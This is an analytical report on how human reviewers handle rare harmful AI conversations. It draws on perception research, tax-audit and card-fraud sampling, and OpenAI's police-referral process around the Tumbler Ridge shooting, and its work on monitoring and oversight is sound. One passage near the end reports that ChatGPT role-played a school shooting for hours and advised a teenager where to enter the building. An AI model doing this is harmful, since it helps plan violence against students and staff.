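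GPT-5.5 was wrong on about 19% of the questions, and at that rate the ideal allocation hardly improves on a proportional one. But in the running example, the ideal allocation would reduce the standard error from about 1,390 harmful conversations a day to 481. That allocation depends on the harm rate in each band, which a team has to estimate from very few harmful cases. A service with a large archive of randomly sampled labels could test how much this matters by replaying the archive at smaller budgets and comparing each method's estimates with the result from the full archive.

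## Experiments on how reviewers perform when harm is rare

The calculations so far treat human labels as correct or assume reviewers make mistakes at a fixed rate. In experiments, people's error rate changes with how often they see what they are looking for and with what software leads them to expect.

### Why people miss rare targets

In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for a tool among overlapping, semi-transparent photographs. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. They also decided much faster that a picture contained no tool when tools were rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect.

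People could miss more targets because they have become worse at recognising them or because they now want more evidence before reporting one. Signal detection theory separates the two:

sensitivity = z(H) − z(F)

criterion = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

H is the share of targets people report, F is the share of non-targets they wrongly report, and z converts a share into standard deviations on a bell curve. A higher criterion means more misses and fewer false alarms.

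*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Rarity raised the criterion (how much evidence people needed before reporting a target) by about 1.8 standard deviations, but had no reliable effect on sensitivity (how well they could tell targets from non-targets). Small studies tended to report larger increases in the criterion, so the true average may be lower. Radiologists and airport security officers were affected about as much as novices.

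The most realistic experiment took place in a working breast clinic. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of 14 radiologists over nine months, which kept the prevalence of cancer at about 1%. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. Six of them later read only those 100 mammograms in a laboratory session, so the prevalence was 50%, and they missed 12%. All six found the same 7 of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, so those 7 were visible on the mammograms.

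False positives fell from 27% in the laboratory to 20% in the clinic. If only the criterion had changed, they should have fallen to about 10%, so the radiologists may also have been less sensitive in the clinic. But with 50 healthy cases, the difference between 10% and 20% is only five mammograms. The radiologists also knew that the laboratory session was an experiment, which could have affected how they read the mammograms.

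*Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* (Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues, 2013) reports that trained screeners miss rare targets too. People may miss far more when targets are extremely rare. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players spotted 92% of illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The rarest items may also have been harder to recognise. Review teams see unusual harms about as rarely as players saw those items. If file deletion makes up 1% of the harm in the example service's top score band, reviewers there see it in one of every 1,250 cases (0.08%).

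### What a 30% miss rate costs

At a 30% miss rate, reviewers recognise 28 of the top band's 40 harmful conversations a day, four fewer than at the 20% miss rate assumed earlier. Those four additional misses cost another $4,000 a day.

Finding 12 more harmful conversations further down the queue would take about 1,140 extra reviews, because only 1.5% of middle-band conversations are harmful and reviewers would miss 30% of those too. The missed cases would also enter the training data, so the next classifier would learn from 28 conversations labeled harmful and 12 similar ones mislabeled as harmless.

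### When people widen the definition

Rarity can also make people report too much. In the first study in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (2018), Levari, Gilbert and colleagues showed people 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from purple to blue. After 200 dots, the researchers made blue ones rarer for some participants, who began to call purplish dots blue. Warning people about the change didn't stop this, nor did telling them to be consistent or paying them for consistency. When blue dots became more common, people narrowed their idea of blue.

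The same thing happened with threatening faces and, more relevantly for a review team, with written text. People acting as an ethics board judged 240 research proposals, and they rejected more of the ambiguous ones once clearly unethical proposals became rare.

In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) showed people dots and reduced the share that were blue from 50% to 10%. People who learned after each answer whether it was right became more reluctant to say "blue", while people who got no feedback became more willing to say it. The researchers suggest that people without feedback notice only that they are saying "no" a lot, and compensate. They think people with feedback become cautious because they notice that most of their mistakes are now false alarms.

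Knowing that targets are rare can have the same effect as feedback. Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025), in *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, point out that radiologists miss rare cancers even without feedback, probably because they know how rare cancer is. Widening of the category is most likely when its boundary is unclear and people have neither feedback nor a known base rate, and it is a less consistent effect than missing rare targets. In their own experiment with blood cells, both experts and novices became more cautious about calling a cell cancerous when they got feedback, and showed little or no shift without it.

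A review team could therefore suffer from either effect. Feedback from appeals is mostly about false alarms, because scammers don't complain when a reviewer lets them go, and it would tend to make reviewers reluctant to flag conversations. Reviewers who audit random conversations under a vague policy, with no feedback, are more likely to widen the definition of harm unless they know how rare harm is. Widening is especially damaging in an audit because false positives already make up most of the estimate. Harm could fall by half without the measured rate falling at all. To detect this, a team could put the same old borderline conversations into the sample every few months and see whether the verdicts change.

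### Deferring to the software

Reviewers of AI conversations usually know that a classifier flagged the case, and they may see its score or a written explanation. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with AI suggestions, some deliberately wrong. Wrong suggestions cut the share of correct ratings from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

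*Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (2026) reports similar behaviour in people checking AI-made video advertisements. Reviewers accepted 75% of an AI judge's findings about faulty products, but only 46% were correct according to people who labelled the advertisements without seeing the judge's output. If both figures cover the same findings, reviewers accepted at least 29 wrong ones in every 100. Some of the gap may come from real faults that the judge found and the labellers missed.

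Reviewers don't always defer to AI. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found deference and four that didn't. All four gave experts tasks that matched their own work, while many of the others used paid online participants with little reason to check carefully. Effort seems to matter too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people corrected fewer of an AI system's mistakes when doing so took extra work. Paying for performance may not help, since common incentives had no effect in *Bias in the Loop* (2025), another experiment on checking AI suggestions.

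People also miss many AI errors that aren't rare. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked AI ratings of teaching videos, with errors planted in about a quarter of the ratings. They caught 44% of the errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study in which doctors caught between a quarter and a third of the errors planted in AI-drafted messages to patients. The example's 80% recognition rate looks optimistic given these results, although spotting a bad rating is a different task from recognising a scam. At a 44% recognition rate, reviewers would recognise about 18 of the top band's 40 harmful conversations.

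### Fatigue from false alarms

In the top band, 460 of the 500 daily cases are false alarms. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which people who repeatedly approve an agent's requests stop paying close attention to them. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models attention as a limited supply and argues that a system sending a person 500 actions a day can end up less safe than one sending five. That result relies on modeled fatigue, not measurements of reviewers.

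Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared 10% or 50% of the time, and attributed most misses of the rare targets to wandering attention (*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*). If they are right, breaks and shorter shifts might help where instructions to be careful don't.

### Seeding the queue with known cases

Airports project fake weapons into X-ray images of real bags, mainly to train and monitor screeners. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested whether seeded cases like these also help people find real targets. In one experiment, 32 students searched for two letters. Adding 50 seeded cases to 150 real ones raised the share of real targets they found from 68.0% to 75.6%, with no significant change in false alarms. In another experiment, the seeded cases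 did not help people find a letter that never appeared in them. Seeding a queue with old phishing messages might therefore not help reviewers catch a new kind of attack.

Seeded cases also use up reviews. At the same ratio, 125 of the example service's 500 daily reviews would go to seeds. If harm is spread evenly through the top band, the other 375 contain 30 harmful conversations, of which reviewers would find about 23. Without seeding, they would find 27 of 40. Dropping the lowest-scoring cases to make room for the seeds would reduce the loss, but the improvement in Becker and colleagues' experiment is too small to make up for so many seeds.

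A few seeds are more useful for measuring how often reviewers miss harm, a use Evans and colleagues also suggest. Five a day would take 1% of the review budget and supply 100 in 20 days, enough to estimate a 30% miss rate with a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points. The team could use the estimate to set its threshold and to correct prevalence estimates for missed harm. The estimated miss rate will be too low if the seeds are easy to spot, which is likely because somebody has already caught them.

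### Practice blocks and feedback

A team could also give reviewers short blocks of practice in which harm is common and they learn the right answers. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and others tried seven remedies in 2007 and only this one worked. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) describes the experiment, in which people searched 1,000 simulated bags, 2% of which contained a weapon, with ten practice blocks of 40 bags in between. Their miss rate was no higher than when half of all bags contained a weapon. But false alarms rose, and other studies found that the benefit wears off within a few dozen cases.

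Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on the costs. In the example's top band, recognising one more percentage point of harmful cases is worth $400 a day, while misjudging one more percentage point of harmless ones costs $460. A remedy that raises both equally therefore loses money. In later experiments with cervical cancer screeners and airport officers, practice blocks also improved sensitivity, which would make them more attractive.

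Caruso and colleagues found that ordinary feedback on every case was associated with a larger shift towards missing targets, presumably because nearly all of it confirms that there was nothing to find. Feedback at the end of a block had no reliable effect, but those results all came from one publication.

### Second readers

If two reviewers made mistakes independently, a second reading of the top band would find 70% of the 12 missed cases, or about eight. Using the same 500 extra reviews on the middle band would find about five harmful conversations. Second readings are therefore a better use of extra staff only if the second reader catches more than about 44% of what the first one missed.

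Two readers' mistakes probably aren't independent, since both readers know that harm is rare. Chen and Howe cite the 2007 experiments as showing that when one searcher misses a target, the other tends to miss it too. Becker and colleagues cite one study in which double reading reduced the low-prevalence effect and another in which it didn't. The case against double reading is clearer when there are no extra staff, because reading 250 top-band cases twice would find at most about 18 harmful conversations, compared with 28 from reading all 500 once.

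Chen and Howe compared double reading with single reading plus many seeded cases, keeping the workload equal. Seeding raised both hits and false alarms, but they found no convincing evidence that it improved sensitivity, and they advise against a clinical trial.

### Hiding the score

Hiding the score should reduce deference, but the evidence is limited. In the advertising experiment, two people reviewed 60 advertisements with the AI judges' findings hidden, and one marked far fewer scenes as faulty than the other. When the findings were visible, the reviewer who had marked fewer scenes marked 59% of them, close to the other reviewers' 64%. Showing the findings made reviewers agree more with each other, but they may have been agreeing on the judges' mistakes.

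If a team shows scores, it should first correct them for rebalancing, because an uncorrected score of 99.99% would probably push reviewers towards judging a case harmful. Even if the scores are hidden, reviewers who work through cases in order of risk can infer a case's score from its position. Shuffling each day's 500 cases would prevent this, although urgent cases might then have to wait.

### From images to long conversations

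There seems to be no published experiment that varies how often content moderators or reviewers of AI conversations see harm. Most of the evidence on missed targets comes from studies in which people search images in seconds. Caruso and colleagues found that most of those studies used a prevalence between 2% and 5%. That is realistic for flagged cases, since the example's middle and top bands contain 1.5% and 8% harm, but it is far higher than the 0.001% in a random audit.

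Becker and colleagues tracked people's eyes as they searched images and found that, without seeding, people had never looked at more than half of the targets they missed. This is probably an even bigger cause of misses in long texts, where a reviewer who expects an agent run to be harmless may stop reading before the message in which the agent sends stolen data.

Reviewers may miss a defect even when they read to the end. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervising AI agents ran tests and inspected the results, but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although their success at finding defects varied widely. A team therefore can't use reviewers' confidence to decide which long cases need a second look.

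## Evidence from tax audits and card fraud

Tax agencies and card companies have spent decades checking a few cases out of many. Their records are useful for deciding how to split a review budget between the riskiest cases and a random audit, a question that experiments on reviewers can't answer.

### How selective labels hide harm

Researchers call labels selective when they exist only for cases that someone chose to review. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces the idea in machine learning to Lakkaraju and colleagues in 2017, and notes that medicine has long studied a similar problem, called verification bias. In the standard example, a judge detains a defendant before trial, so nobody learns whether that person would have returned to court (*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, 2025). *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024)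 lists financial auditing and content moderation among the fields with this problem.

In the running example, the classifier flags 90 of the day's 100 harmful conversations, so its true recall is 90%. If reviewers had time to read every flagged conversation and made no mistakes, they would confirm all 90. The team would then measure recall by dividing the known harmful conversations that the classifier flagged by all known harmful conversations, which gives 90/90, or 100%. The 10 harmful conversations that the classifier missed are absent from both counts. With the actual budget, reviewers recognise 32 harmful conversations in the top band, and measured recall is still 100% (32/32).

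Unflagged conversations do not affect measured recall. If a new attack added 50 harmful conversations a day and the classifier scored them all low, true recall would fall to 60%, but measured recall would stay at 100%.

Retraining can make the blind spot harder to remove. If the team treats unreviewed conversations as harmless, the 10 missed ones are mislabeled as harmless in the training data, and the next classifier learns to score similar conversations low. A better classifier can also look worse when tested only on the known cases. Suppose a new one flags 85 of the 90 known harmful conversations and all 10 of the missed ones. Its true recall is 95%, compared with 90% for the old classifier, but on the known cases its recall is 94%, compared with 100% for the old one.

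De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) argue in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* that the standard statistical corrections for unrepresentative samples often fail here, even when the data record everything that influenced the choice of cases. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gets exact answers only by assuming that the choice depended on recorded features alone and that every kind of case had a real chance of selection, two conditions that a random audit meets by design.

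### Tax audits

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) uses separate audits for search and measurement. Its research audits cover a stratified random sample of about 15,000 tax returns a year, which examiners check almost line by line. The IRS uses the results to estimate the tax gap, the difference between what people owe and what they pay, and to train a model that scores returns for risk. Its operational audits target returns that look likely to understate the tax owed, and the IRS doesn't use their results for the estimate or to train that model. The IRS also uses newer machine learning methods to pick out high-risk returns from wealthy people, large partnerships and hedge funds, according to *Balancing Innovation and Oversight* (2025).

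Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, tested whether one set of audits could do both jobs. They treated the research audits from 2006 to 2014 as the whole population. In each simulated year, a program chose 600 returns to audit from more than 10,000, each with 500 features. Results arrived a year late, so the program chose at random for the first two years.

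Adaptive Bin Sampling predicts how much unpaid tax each audit would find. It can select some of the returns with the highest predictions outright. It then rescales the remaining predictions, using a setting that controls how strongly the draw favours risky returns, and groups returns with similar values into bins. For each remaining audit, it draws a bin with probability proportional to the bin's average value, then a return at random from that bin. Because each return's chance of selection is known, the audits can give an unbiased estimate for the population.

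The table gives the total tax found, the bias and standard deviation of the estimated average underpayment, and the share of audits that found less than $200.

| Audits chosen | Tax found | Bias | Standard deviation | Found under $200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at random | $12.7m | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |
| Highest predictions only | $43.6m | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| Mostly highest, some random, model-based estimate | $41.3m | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
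| Same audits, estimate from the random ones only | $41.3m | 4.3% | 37.4% | 38.3% |
| Adaptive bins, more revenue | $41.5m | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |
| Adaptive bins, steadier estimate | $40.5m | 0.6% | 24.5% | 38.3% |

Choosing about 10% of audits at random cut the bias of the model-based estimate from 16.4% to 6.1%. It also reduced the tax found by about 5%, though the confidence intervals for revenue overlap.

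Henderson and colleagues prefer adaptive bins because public agencies need unbiased estimates. Adaptive bins do worse when bias and standard deviation are combined into a typical error, which is roughly 31% for the first adaptive setting, 19% for auditing only the highest predictions, and 10% for the mixture with a model-based estimate. The mixture was slightly biased but usually closest to the truth. A team can't count on the same result elsewhere, because it needs a random audit to measure the bias.

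Giving priority to returns with uncertain predictions led to more audits of high earners without raising more money, perhaps because their underpayments are harder to predict.

These results are hard to apply to AI services mainly because tax errors are much more common than harmful conversations. Nearly half of the random audits found at least $200, so 60 random audits a year would supply about 28 useful examples. If the example service used the same 10% of its budget to review random conversations, its 50 random reviews a day would find one harmful conversation about every 2,000 days.

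### Card fraud

Card fraud is a closer match to AI deployments than tax audits are. *Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, 2017) studied more than 75 million online payments by European cardholders, of which about 0.2% were fraudulent. A classifier ranks the payments that pass the automatic checks, and investigators phone the owners of the riskiest cards to ask whether the payments were genuine. The experiments assumed that investigators could check 100 cards a day.

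All other labels arrive late. Some cardholders notice a fraud and dispute it. After a set period, such as a month, the company assumes every undisputed payment was genuine. *Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (2026) puts the usual delay for reliable fraud labels at weeks to months.

Dal Pozzolo and colleagues trained one classifier on the investigators' recent labels and another on the delayed ones, then averaged the two classifiers' scores. The table shows results for ten months of payments, with a one-week delay.

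| Labels used for training | Fraudulent cards per 100 checked | ROC area |
|---|---|---|
| Investigators' recent labels | 32 | 0.87 |
| Delayed labels | 25 | 0.94 |
| Both, pooled in one classifier | 25 | 0.91 |
| Both, two classifiers averaged | 37 | 0.94 |
| Every label without delay (impossible in practice) | 30 | 0.96 |

The classifier trained only on investigators' selective labels found slightly more fraud in its top 100 than the one trained on all labels, although it ranked payments as a whole much worse. Its training cases resembled the suspicious payments that investigators check. But the best system also used the delayed labels, which include frauds that no investigator looked at.

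The researchers also reweighted the investigators' labels to resemble all payments, which lowered the number of fraudulent cards per 100 from 32 to 26. This correction gives the least weight to the cases most likely to be reviewed, which are also the most likely to be fraudulent. It did work when the researchers instead picked training cases at random from payments above €500.

Fraudsters and honest customers both change their behavior over time. To imitate a sudden change, the researchers joined payments from non-consecutive months. The share of checked cards that were fraudulent fell afterward by 12.5% for the classifier trained on delayed labels and by 7.7% for the combined system, so recent labels seem to help a classifier adapt.

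None of this involved random checks. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues think investigators would ignore requests to check payments that are probably genuine. *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Carcillo, Le Borgne and colleagues, 2018) simulated such requests on 12 million payments over 60 days. Using 5 of the 100 daily checks on random payments found significantly less fraud than using all 100 on the highest-scoring payments. Checking the payments the classifier was least sure about didn't find more fraud than checking the highest-scoring ones either.

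At a fraud rate of 0.2%, however, 300 random checks would find 0.6 frauds on average. The experiment measured the downside of random checks but left almost no chance of finding a new kind of fraud with them. *FAA Framework* (2025) still describes random sampling as crucial for that purpose.

Each day, Carcillo and colleagues added 1,000 random unchecked payments to the training data and labelled them all genuine, which raised precision in the top 100 by 5.8%. A service could do the same with unreviewed conversations, but the classifier would still get no examples of the harm it misses.

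### Newer studies of random selection

Reviewing only the highest-scoring cases can prevent a model from learning, however long the reviews continue. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (Revelas, Boldea and Werker, 2025) simulated an insurer whose claims had two features, each between 0 and 1. Each feature raised the risk of fraud, with a true weight of 1. The highest-risk rule always chose claims with both features at 1. From those claims, the model could learn only that the weights add up to 2, so weights of 1.5 and 0.5 would fit equally well. After 1,000 investigations, the estimates had settled on wrong values. Choosing claims at random, with probability proportional to their predicted risk, produced correct estimates.

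Every claim in this simulation had at least a 50% chance of being fraudulent, so many of the randomly drawn claims were fraudulent. At the example service, the same rule would assign only 200 of the 500 reviews to the top band, and reviewers would open about 19 harmful conversations a day instead of 40.

Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, asks how many random audits a company needs before it lets software approve payments alone. Audits take reviewers' time, but they also supply evidence that can let software handle more payments. In one data set of online payments, with a three-day delay in labels, people reviewed 27.0% of all payments at a 5% audit rate, 23.2% at a 10% rate, and 37.6% at a 30% rate. In two other data sets with no delay, the best of the rates tested was 20%.

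Old audits are less useful if fraud is changing. When Deng allowed for the fraud rate rising each day by 2.5% of the permitted limit, the share of payments that software could handle fell from 84.4% to 5.4%. Deng also proves that past audits can't guarantee anything about current risk without an assumption about how fast that risk changes.

These audit rates suit a fraud limit of 2%. In the simplest case, about 150 clean audits can establish that limit with 95% confidence, but the example service would need 300,000 clean audits to put a useful limit on missed harm.

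### How large the random share should be

Choosing a fixed share of reviews at random guarantees some evidence that doesn't depend on the classifier and keeps results comparable over time. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), a proposal for checking that people still understand research done by AI, recommends choosing some audits at random so that auditors can track trends. *ReplayAudit* (2026), a method for checking outsourced AI training, uses part of its budget to check the most anomalous steps and the rest to check steps chosen uniformly at random.

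But a small random share of reviews detects only large blind spots in the classifier. Suppose the example service moves 50 reviews a day from the lowest-scoring cases in the top band to random conversations. It then misses at most four harmful conversations a day that it would otherwise have reviewed. If the classifier misses a new attack that happens 1,000 times a day, the random reviews will take about 200 days on average to include one. By then, moving the reviews will have caused the service to miss up to 800 harmful conversations, but a classifier retrained on the new attack might send reviewers hundreds a day. If the classifier misses only 10 harmful conversations a day, the random reviews will take about 55 years on average to include one.

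An adaptive exploration share would grow when exploration finds something. *Computer-Assisted Fraud Detection, From Active Learning to Reward Maximization* (2018) describes an algorithm that randomly chooses among several selection strategies and adjusts their probabilities, within upper and lower limits, based on the results. Simulations in *An Adaptive Sampling Framework for Detecting Localized Concept Drift under Label Scarcity* (2025) also support limiting exploration. In one setting, detecting a change that affected 1% of possible inputs took about 41 steps on average at an exploration rate of 20%, compared with 64 steps at 80%.

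When harm is very rare, though, exploration finds nothing almost every day, even when there is a large blind spot. The algorithm would cut exploration to its lower limit and leave it there, so the team would still have to choose a fixed share. The team would do better to raise the share in response to events it can detect without labels, such as a new model release or a burst of user complaints.

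Setting aside even a small share of reviews for random cases is hard to defend when any missed case could be fatal. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) studies child abuse hotlines, where staff learn the outcome only for the calls they decide to investigate. Investigating a random call instead of a high-risk one could leave a child in danger. But children in cases that the model wrongly scores low are also in danger, and without random review nobody is looking for them. In the paper's simulations, models trained on outcomes became less accurate when only investigated calls had labels.

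Which consideration matters more depends on how much harm the classifier misses. If it misses 10 harmful conversations in 10 million, 50 random reviews a day would prevent practically no harm, and the four high-scoring cases they displace might be deadly. A team in this position should use extra staff time for exploration and focus it where missed harm is more likely, such as on conversations flagged by a second, differently built classifier. It can keep a much smaller uniform sample to watch for large failures.

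### Where the comparison breaks

Tax examiners and fraud investigators can usually establish facts that a conversation log doesn't contain. For example, an investigator can ask a cardholder whether she made a payment. But when an attacker's request to a chatbot reads like a defender's, a second reviewer of the same log may be no more able to tell which it is than the first. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) addresses a similar problem in neurology, where treatment decisions can prevent doctors from learning whether a patient would have recovered. It evaluates predictions separately for patients with known outcomes and for those whose outcomes experts can only guess. A review team could likewise count unclear conversations separately.

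Henderson and colleagues caution that IRS research audits may be inaccurate for the highest earners, and card companies count any fraud that nobody notices as a genuine payment. But victims of card fraud report many of the cases that the classifier missed. In AI deployments, a user who got help writing malware won't report it, and the people it harms may never learn that an AI system was involved.

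Lost money is also easier to replace than most of what a harmful AI conversation can destroy. The IRS can collect unpaid tax a year late, but nobody can reverse a death or recall stolen data. Irreversible harm makes it worse both to skip a high-scoring case and to leave a blind spot, so it doesn't settle how large the random share should be. But it does make waiting 200 days for a random audit to reveal a new attack dangerous. A service can find some blind spots sooner by having testers stage attacks before it releases a model, because the team already knows which of those conversations the classifier should flag.

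## Human review of flagged ChatGPT conversations

When a ChatGPT conversation suggests that someone is planning an attack, OpenAI's staff have to decide, mostly from what the user typed, whether to ban the account, tell the police or do nothing. A card company, by contrast, can phone a customer to ask about a suspicious payment. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how its staff decide, and press reports and lawsuits about one mass shooting have added details the company did not publish.

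### From flag to police referral

OpenAI scans conversations with classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known files. When a tool flags a conversation or an account, a trained reviewer examines the flagged exchange, the surrounding conversation and any relevant pattern in the user's behaviour over time. The reviewer can dismiss the flag, give it low priority, decide that the user broke the rules, or refer the case for closer investigation, and each decision has its own threshold.

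| Decision | Test | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Flag | Automated tools find signs of a violation or harm | A person reviews the case |
| Ban | The user has committed a bannable offence | The user loses access and can appeal |
| In-depth investigation | There are signs of potentially serious real-world harm | Staff assess the risk using structured criteria |
| Police referral | The risk of harm to others is imminent and credible | OpenAI notifies the police |

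Past bans are a poor source of labels for a classifier meant to predict violence, because a ban depends on what the user has already done, while a referral to the police depends on what the user is likely to do next. For example, someone who keeps asking for bomb recipes out of curiosity may deserve a ban but not a referral, while someone who asks harmless-looking questions about a colleague's daily routine may be far more dangerous without breaking any rule.

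A case reaches the police only if it passes every stage, so the pass rates multiply. Suppose 100 users reveal real plans for an attack. If the automated tools flag 90% of them, reviewers recognise 80% of those flagged, and investigators refer 25% of those recognised, the police hear about 18. Flagging all 100 would raise that to only 20. Referring 50% instead of 25% would raise it from 18 to 36, but would also send the police to more people who were never going to hurt anyone.

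OpenAI's post gives no figures for any stage, and Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late* criticised the company for sharing so little about how the system works. Al-Sibai's *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement* quotes an earlier OpenAI post that described the reviewers as "a small team". The most important missing figure may be how long a flag waits for review. A test that requires imminent harm works only if somebody reads the conversation quickly, because a report is of little use to the police once the planned date of an attack has passed.

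### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated systems flagged a user in British Columbia who had described scenes of gun violence to ChatGPT over several days. About a dozen employees examined the messages, according to Wall Street Journal reporting summarised in Financial Express' *The chatbot killer*. Some thought the threat might be real and wanted to inform the Canadian authorities, while others doubted the case met the standard for doing so. OpenAI banned the account but did not contact the police. A spokeswoman later said a referral would have required "a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others."

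The user then opened a second account, which OpenAI says it didn't discover until after the attack (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). On February 10, 2026, according to the authorities, she killed her mother and half-brother at home, then five students and a teacher at a school in Tumbler Ridge, and then herself. About two dozen other people were injured. Less than two weeks later, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported the earlier flag and ban. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has since apologised to the town for not alerting the police.

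Accounts differ on who made the decision in June. Thirty complaints filed in September 2026 allege that OpenAI's investigators judged the threat credible and recommended telling the police, and that the global affairs team, which handles public relations, overruled them. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told Bond that the head of that team had no part in the decision and that public relations did not influence it. In the parts of his statement that Bond quotes, Kwon doesn't say whether the investigators recommended telling the police. The Journal's sources said employees disagreed with one another, which is consistent with either account.

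OpenAI detected the first account eight months before the attack. A better classifier or a shorter queue would not have changed the outcome in June, because the case had already reached the people who could refer it, and they decided it did not meet the threshold. OpenAI failed to detect the second account, partly because banning the first ended the conversations it knew to watch and left the user free to start new ones elsewhere.

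A referral might not have prevented the shooting either. Local police had already visited the suspect's home several times over mental-health concerns and at one point temporarily removed firearms. Officers who knew this history might have treated a warning from OpenAI as urgent, or as one more report about someone they had already assessed.

The word "imminent" may have mattered most. The attack came eight months after the flag, so the threat could have been credible in June without being imminent. A rule that requires a threat to be both credible and imminent excludes people who are serious but have not yet chosen a date.

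OpenAI has since loosened its test. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice-president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, on February 26, 16 days after the attack. According to BetaKit's *OpenAI says it would have reported Tumbler Ridge shooter to police*, O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had spent several months refining its criteria with outside experts, and that it would refer the same messages to the police if it found them now. Some of that work must have begun before the attack. The process that OpenAI published in April still requires an imminent and credible risk, but staff can now identify such a risk even if the user has not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack.

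The company's assurance about the same messages is weak evidence that the new criteria work, because everyone applying them knew how the case ended. A fairer test would mix the June messages with those of other flagged users and give them to reviewers who did not recognise the case.

Solomon asked for something similar on a larger scale. In March he told Altman to reassess every message that OpenAI had flagged in the past year and decide whether it should go to the police (Osman, 2026, *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*). Comparing the old and new decisions would show how much the change in criteria matters, though it could not reveal harm that the tools never flagged. At the example service, rereading only the flags that staff had already reviewed would use up another year's review budget. Starting with cases that investigators examined but did not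 refer to the police would take far less time and probably find most of the decisions that ought to change.

### When to call the police

OpenAI's staff argued about the referral threshold before the attack. Mint, also summarising the Wall Street Journal, describes a meeting in the summer of 2025 at which employees from several departments reviewed about 10 cases to settle the criteria. The investigators wanted to refer far more cases. The legal team argued for more privacy, a view Altman had reportedly also expressed. The company also cited the distress that unannounced police visits cause young people and their families.

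When OpenAI disclosed in 2025 that it might report users who threatened others, Al-Sibai found many people furious that it scanned their conversations at all. After the Tumbler Ridge shooting, most critics said it had reported too little. *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (Tech Times UK, 2026) reports that British Columbia sued the company in California for failing to warn the police. In *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, Owen and Hayes (2026) urged the Canadian government to regulate chatbots. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told Bond that the only people looking at AI companies' safety systems are those who make money from them, and called for an independent regulator.

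Much of this disagreement is about costs, and the cost-based threshold used earlier for reviews can be adapted to referrals. Let p be the probability that a user will attack, B the value of preventing the attack, s the chance that a referral prevents it, and D the harm done by a needless police visit. Leaving out staff time, a referral is worthwhile when

p ≥ D / (sB + D)

Suppose a referral prevents one attack in ten. If preventing an attack is worth 1,000 needless visits, the threshold for calling the police is about a 1% risk of an attack. If it is worth 100, the threshold is about 9%, and if it is worth 10,000, about 0.1%. Two employees who agreed about how dangerous a user was could therefore disagree about whether to call the police. Most people would probably take "imminent and credible" to mean a risk well above 1%, though the phrase doesn't specify a number.

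The formula includes only the harm to the person the police visit. If users stop confiding in ChatGPT because they fear being reported, the policy as a whole does further harm, which would justify a higher threshold. The size of this effect seems to be unknown.

Two other cases from the summer meeting show how hard it is to judge such decisions by their outcomes. OpenAI had contacted the police about a high-school student in Tennessee who appeared to be planning a school shooting. It decided not to contact them about a teenager in Texas who role-played shooting his teachers and classmates and had uploaded a map of his school and photographs of himself with a gun. ChatGPT played along for hours, advising him where to enter the building. According to Mint, employees know of no violence by him since. But if he had a 5% chance of carrying out an attack, the decision not to refer him would look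 right 95% of the time, even though the risk would be five times the 1% threshold.

News reports also give a biased sample of OpenAI's decisions. When OpenAI does not report a user, the case becomes international news if the user goes on to kill people, but if the user does nothing, it appears only if an employee talks to a journalist. Such cases can reveal a weakness in the process, but not what share of OpenAI's decisions are wrong.

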